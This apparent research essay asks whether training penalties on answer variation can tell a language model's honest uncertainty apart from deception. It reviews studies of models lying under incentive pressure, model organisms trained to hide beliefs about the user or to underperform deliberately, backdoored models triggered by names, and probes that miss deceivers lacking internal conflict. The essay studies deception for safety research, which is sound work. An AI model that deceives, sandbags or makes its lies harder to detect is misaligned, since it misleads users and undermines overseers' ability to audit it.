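A penalty on variation can't by itself distinguish honest doubt from deception. A model that is uncertain of an answer and a model that sometimes misreports one can produce the same spread of answers, and the penalty pushes each toward its more common answer. Some evidence suggests that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, which would make a penalty useful on average, but part of the difference arises because deceptive answers are rarer. Other signals look more promising, such as a gap between a model's assertions and its reported beliefs. No published experiment appears to measure deception and honest uncertainty under the same penalty.

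### The hope that lies are unstable

Training a model to answer consistently should favor honesty if its deceptive answers appear only on some samples or for some wordings, while its honest answers stay the same across them.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Think Before You Lie*. They tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on everyday dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. The model chooses between an honest option and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

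When the models had to answer immediately, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more.

The team then disturbed the answers in three ways: they reworded the dilemmas, including by swapping the order of the options; sampled five pieces of reasoning for each dilemma at a temperature of 1; and added a little random noise to the model's activations at every token. In all three tests, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than honest answers flipped to deceptive ones, though the paper shows the rates only in charts. Noise added just once, before an immediate answer, mostly had no effect.

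Yuan and colleagues call deception "metastable", which means it lasts only until something disturbs it. But they did not train any models, so they did not test a penalty. The models they studied recommended what a person should do in a dilemma, which isn't the same as lying to a user. The dilemmas also don't depend on facts the model might not know, so the results aren't evidence about honest doubt.

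If reasoning makes models more honest, some stability terms could make them less honest by shortening it. The certainty rewards shortened reasoning in the code experiments, but nobody has checked whether this affected honesty.

### How much of the difference is rarity?

Deceptive answers would flip at a higher rate than honest ones under resampling simply because they are less common. Suppose a model gives 800 honest answers and 200 deceptive ones, and the team samples a new answer to each dilemma. The new batch should again contain about 800 honest answers, so about as many answers must flip each way. If 100 flip each way, half of the deceptive answers have changed but only 12.5% of the honest ones. The deceptive answers' flip rate is four times as high however many flip, because honest answers are four times as common. Any minority answer would look fragile in this test, including a correct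 one.

The rewording test has the same problem if the original wording isn't special. A rise in the total share of honest answers after a disturbance would be better evidence of fragility. Reasoning produced such a rise, since it made the models more honest overall. Noise might too, but a difference in flip rates doesn't show that.

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by using equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses. They took two pieces of reasoning that led to the same choice, blended the model's internal states at the end of each, and checked whether the choice stayed the same at every point between them. With Gemma 3 12B, it did for all of the honest pairs but only 84% of the deceptive pairs. With Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 100% and 50%. With the two 4-billion-parameter models, the choice stayed the same for every pair of both kinds until the team added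 noise. Deception therefore seems more fragile than honesty in some models, but not to the same degree in all of them.

Even if the fragility is real, a penalty might not work, because it acts on each prompt separately. A model that is 80% honest might answer every dilemma honestly 80% of the time, or it might always be honest on 80% of the dilemmas and always deceptive on the rest. Making answers more consistent would remove deception from the first model but change nothing in the second. The flips show that real models aren't entirely like the second one, but not how often deception is already the majority answer to a prompt.

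### Lies that don't vary

Strategic deception should be more consistent across samples than honest doubt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that the most dangerous misalignment may require a model to be aware of its hidden goal in many contexts, so that it can follow a coherent plan across separate conversations without getting caught. A model that maintained its deception in only some samples would be much easier to catch.

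The researchers' own experiments show that training can produce a fairly coherent deceiver. They made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind treats the user as female but hides this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about it.

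The team tested whether such beliefs carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Organisms that deliberately underperformed at math reasoned about doing so on 94% of new math questions. These figures show hidden beliefs affecting behavior well outside the training data, but they don't measure how stable a lie is across samples. The team also had to drop one planned organism because it didn't lie consistently enough, so the stability of a lie seems to depend on the model and on how it learned to lie.

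A penalty on variation would therefore be most likely to remove occasional lies and leave strategic ones in place. It could also make the remaining lies harder to find, because an auditor who asks the same question several times would no longer get conflicting answers.

How much this matters depends on how many failures are systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides model errors into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between samples. Variance makes up a larger share of the error on questions where models reason for longer. This suggests that many failures on long tasks don't come from a coherent plan, and most errors aren't lies anyway.

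### Two prompts with the same split

Two questions can each get a 60/40 split of answers. One is about the minor composer's birth year, which the model doesn't know. The other is the earlier question about Australia's capital, where the model knows the answer is Canberra but sometimes says Sydney to a user who has offered a tip.

A penalty on sample variance has only the split to work with. If training simply strengthens the majority answer, it ends like this:

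| Question | Answers before | Entropy before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year (really 1874) | 1871: 60%, 1874: 40% | 0.673 | Always 1871 |
| Capital, small tip | Canberra: 60%, Sydney: 40% | 0.673 | Always Canberra |
| Capital, larger tip | Canberra: 40%, Sydney: 60% | 0.673 | Always Sydney |

In the first row, the penalty hides the model's guessing. In the second, it produces the result developers hope for, although in practice chance can tip a 60/40 split toward the minority answer. In the third, it turns an occasional lie into a permanent one.

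If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average squared error in the composer's case is 0.6 before training, of which 0.36 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance. After training, the model always gives the same wrong answer, so variance falls to 0 but squared bias rises to 1, which raises the total error from 0.6 to 1.

If the model answered "probably 1871, about 60% likely" every time, a penalty on variation between answers would not remove its doubt, because the answers would not vary. The penalty could remove doubt that shows up only as disagreement between samples. A developer could reduce this risk by first training the model to state its doubt, for example with a calibration reward.

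### Changing the framing

If a model misreports a fact because of an incentive, its answers should change when the incentive does. Plain ignorance gives no such reason to change. Suppose each question comes in two framings, one neutral and one with a tip:

| | Birth year (1871 / 1874) | Capital (Canberra / Sydney) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral framing | 60 / 40 | 100 / 0 |
| Framing with a tip | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 |
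| Average of the two | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Part within framings | 0.673 | 0.250 |
| Part between framings | 0 | 0.423 |

The last two rows add up to the entropy of the average answer distribution. The part within framings is the average entropy of the two framings, and the part between framings is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The questions look identical when an evaluator pools the answers, but all of the variation in answers about the composer is within framings, while most of the variation in answers about the capital is between them.

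An entropy penalty reduces the spread of answers within each framing of a question. It would push the model hard toward a single answer on the composer question, where the doubt is honest, and would push it toward Sydney on the tipped question about Australia, where Sydney is the majority answer. Consistency training that copies the neutral answer does much better on both questions. It teaches the model to say Canberra despite the tip and preserves the 60/40 split on the composer question, as long as the training targets reproduce the full spread of neutral answers rather than only the most common one.

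The test can still be wrong in both directions. A model that doesn't know the birth year may be easy to sway, so a user's hint could shift its answer without deception, but a model that says Sydney in every framing would pass. The training also depends on honest neutral answers, and it often made sycophancy worse in the UK AI Security Institute's sycophantic models.

### Comparing belief with statement

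Another approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, distinguish this reported belief from commitment, which is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged. Both run from 0 to 1, and the difference between them is

gap = commitment − belief

Three open models responded to 734 scenarios from three benchmarks, under instructions that ranged from simply answering to giving a false answer with maximum certainty. A separate model read each response and its reasoning and flagged attempts to mislead. It was instructed not to flag ordinary errors.

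When instructed to give false answers, the models reported an average belief of about 0.05 to 0.12 in their deceptive answers. Their reported commitment was higher and much easier to change. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B reported a commitment of 0.44 when told to make a false answer seem honest and 0.85 when also told to sound as certain as possible, while its reported belief stayed low, at 0.07 and 0.05 respectively.

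Two of the benchmarks also used conflicting incentives and pressure to produce deception without asking for it. The main comparison covered Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In every comparison, the average gap was positive for flagged responses (0.03 to 0.31) and negative for the others (−0.17 to just below zero). When the models judged their answers in a new conversation without the original instructions, their average belief was still lower for flagged answers (0.16 to 0.56) than for other answers (0.77 to 0.81).

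Low belief was a good but imperfect warning sign of deception when the model had not been instructed to lie. On the two benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM, where 0.5 is chance. The study's highest figure, 0.99, comes from pooling responses across all the instructions, so it may partly reflect differences between the instructions.

However, low belief can't separate deception from doubt, because an honest guess should also get a low score. The gap between belief and commitment might separate them better. A model that is 60% sure of 1871 might report 0.6 for both, while a model that is lying about Canberra might report a belief of 0.07 and a commitment of 0.44. Yet belief detected deception better than the gap did in all four comparisons. That may be because the benchmarks contain few honest guesses to confuse with lies. Most of the unflagged responses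 had fairly high belief.

Training can also make the signal unreliable. Asad and colleagues tested models with backdoors that make them answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a prompt contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Average reported belief in these false answers was 0.84 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the Qwen model, neither belief nor commitment identified the false answers much better than chance. The models may have come to treat the answers as true, or they may only have learned to report beliefs that match them.

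A developer who penalized the gap directly would run into this problem, because the model could close the gap by raising its reported belief instead of giving a true answer. Lowering commitment would at least make lies less persuasive. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

### Looking inside the model

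A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal deception. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning before the model stated a decision, then asked another model to predict its choice. The predictions were about 97% accurate for honest choices and 53% accurate for deceptive ones, which is no better than chance. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies from a model's internal activations, usually by feeding them to a small classifier called a probe. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes, along with a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to unrelated follow-up questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified, so random guessing scores 50%.

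| Detector | Lies prompted by instructions | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 85% | 50% |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, reached 82% on the trained organisms. But the team had selected responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning.

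The prompted test also excludes honest doubt by design. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they could be sure a false answer was a lie. This is a sensible way to study lying, but the 85% figure therefore doesn't show how often the detectors would mistake a sincere guess for a lie.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) addresses that question more directly by measuring how widely a model's internal states spread beyond their eight main directions, on the theory that knowing one thing while saying another adds competing structure. Instructed lies scored higher than honest answers on every fact tested. The table also includes hallucinations, wrong answers the model gives without knowing the truth.

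| Model | Honest answers | Hallucinations | Instructed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

On Phi-3-mini, the scores for lies and hallucinations didn't overlap. On the smallest instruction-tuned model (1.5 billion parameters), hallucinations also scored above honest answers, and Nyoma concludes that the measure can fail to distinguish deception from uncertainty on that model.

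The prompts may also explain some of the separation, because the lies came from a roleplay instruction and longer prompts raise the score. Nyoma corrected for length when comparing lies with honest answers, but not when comparing them with hallucinations. In both models, hallucinations score between honest answers and lies, so a penalty on this score would penalize honest mistakes as well as deception.

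A detector trained on instructed lies may also work less well on lies that a model tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a moderate loss in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% balanced accuracy on unprompted ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unprompted lies. The first probe was much worse at telling invented facts from omissions.

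A model that gives false answers may also have no internal conflict to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave with equal hostility. Probes detected the one that hid its hostility but missed the one that generated justifications for it, because the second model's internal states lacked the sign of conflict the probes relied on. Training for agreement might also remove this sign if it made a model's reasoning fit its false answers, but the paper doesn't test that.

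### A reward that allows "unsure"

A consistency reward can also accept doubt as an answer. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward for judge models, which decide whether an AI response breaks a set of rules and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

The judges often found a violation when given one rule by itself but passed the same response when given all 57 rules together. The team therefore trained the judge so that its verdict on the full set would match the verdicts that the original model gave on each rule separately. The full verdict should be "yes" if any separate verdict is "yes", and "unsure" if none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure".

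The team asked about each rule twice and calculated the rewards from how often each verdict appeared:

- reward for "yes" = 1 − Π P(not yes)
- reward for "unsure" = Π P(not yes) − Π P(no)
- reward for "no" = Π P(no)

Each product runs over all the rules. Suppose that only one rule is in question and the judge always answers "no" to the others:

| Two verdicts on the rule | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "unsure" | Reward for "no" |
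|---|---|---|---|
| unsure, unsure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unsure, no | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| yes, no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the best response is to admit doubt, so consistency and honesty about uncertainty favor the same answer. In the last row, the judge's contradictory answers are a sign of doubt, but answering "unsure" earns no reward. The reward preserves doubt the model already states, but does not reward turning disagreement into stated doubt. A version for the composer's birth year would first have to turn disagreement into stated doubt.

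Training reduced Gemma-4-31B's rate of inconsistent verdicts on new cases from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model still used all three verdicts, and its verdicts on individual rules changed only 3.7% of the time. The same method also made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but largely because the model began answering "yes" to the full set almost every time.

The reward may encourage "yes" answers. If each of 57 separate verdicts had a 2% chance of being "yes", the chance of at least one "yes" would be 68%, so a long list of rules makes "yes" a safe guess. An "unsure" option therefore doesn't prevent collapse. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with, so they couldn't check whether the judge was unsure when it should have been. Their experiment also didn't involve deception.

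Stated doubt can be a lie. The model organism that claims to have no information about the user's gender gives a stable, modest answer, but its French translation shows that the answer is false, because it uses that information. The same check could work for the composer's birth year. A model that is really unsure whether he was born in 1871 or 1874 should also be unsure whether he was alive in 1872.

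### The missing experiment

Each existing study covers only part of the question. Jin and colleagues varied an entropy term and measured confidence in right and wrong answers, but did not measure deception. Africa and Mani applied consistency training to models with known faults, but did not test whether the training preserved honest doubt. The self-distillation studies tracked doubt in written reasoning, mostly on mathematics and science problems that gave the model no reason to deceive.

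A direct test would need two sets of questions on which the model's answers vary equally. The first would cover facts the model doesn't know, and the second would cover facts it gets right when nothing is at stake but sometimes misreports under pressure. Yuan and colleagues' dataset already includes questions of the second kind. In one, the user asks whether New York City is in the United States and threatens to cut the power to a hospital if the model says yes.

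The experimenters would then train copies of one model, varying only the penalty's weight. They would measure how often each copy misreports facts it knows and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy on facts it doesn't know. The known facts should include some that the model misreports more often than not before this training. If misreporting disappeared only for facts the model already reported correctly most of the time, the penalty would have strengthened the more common answer without favoring honesty.
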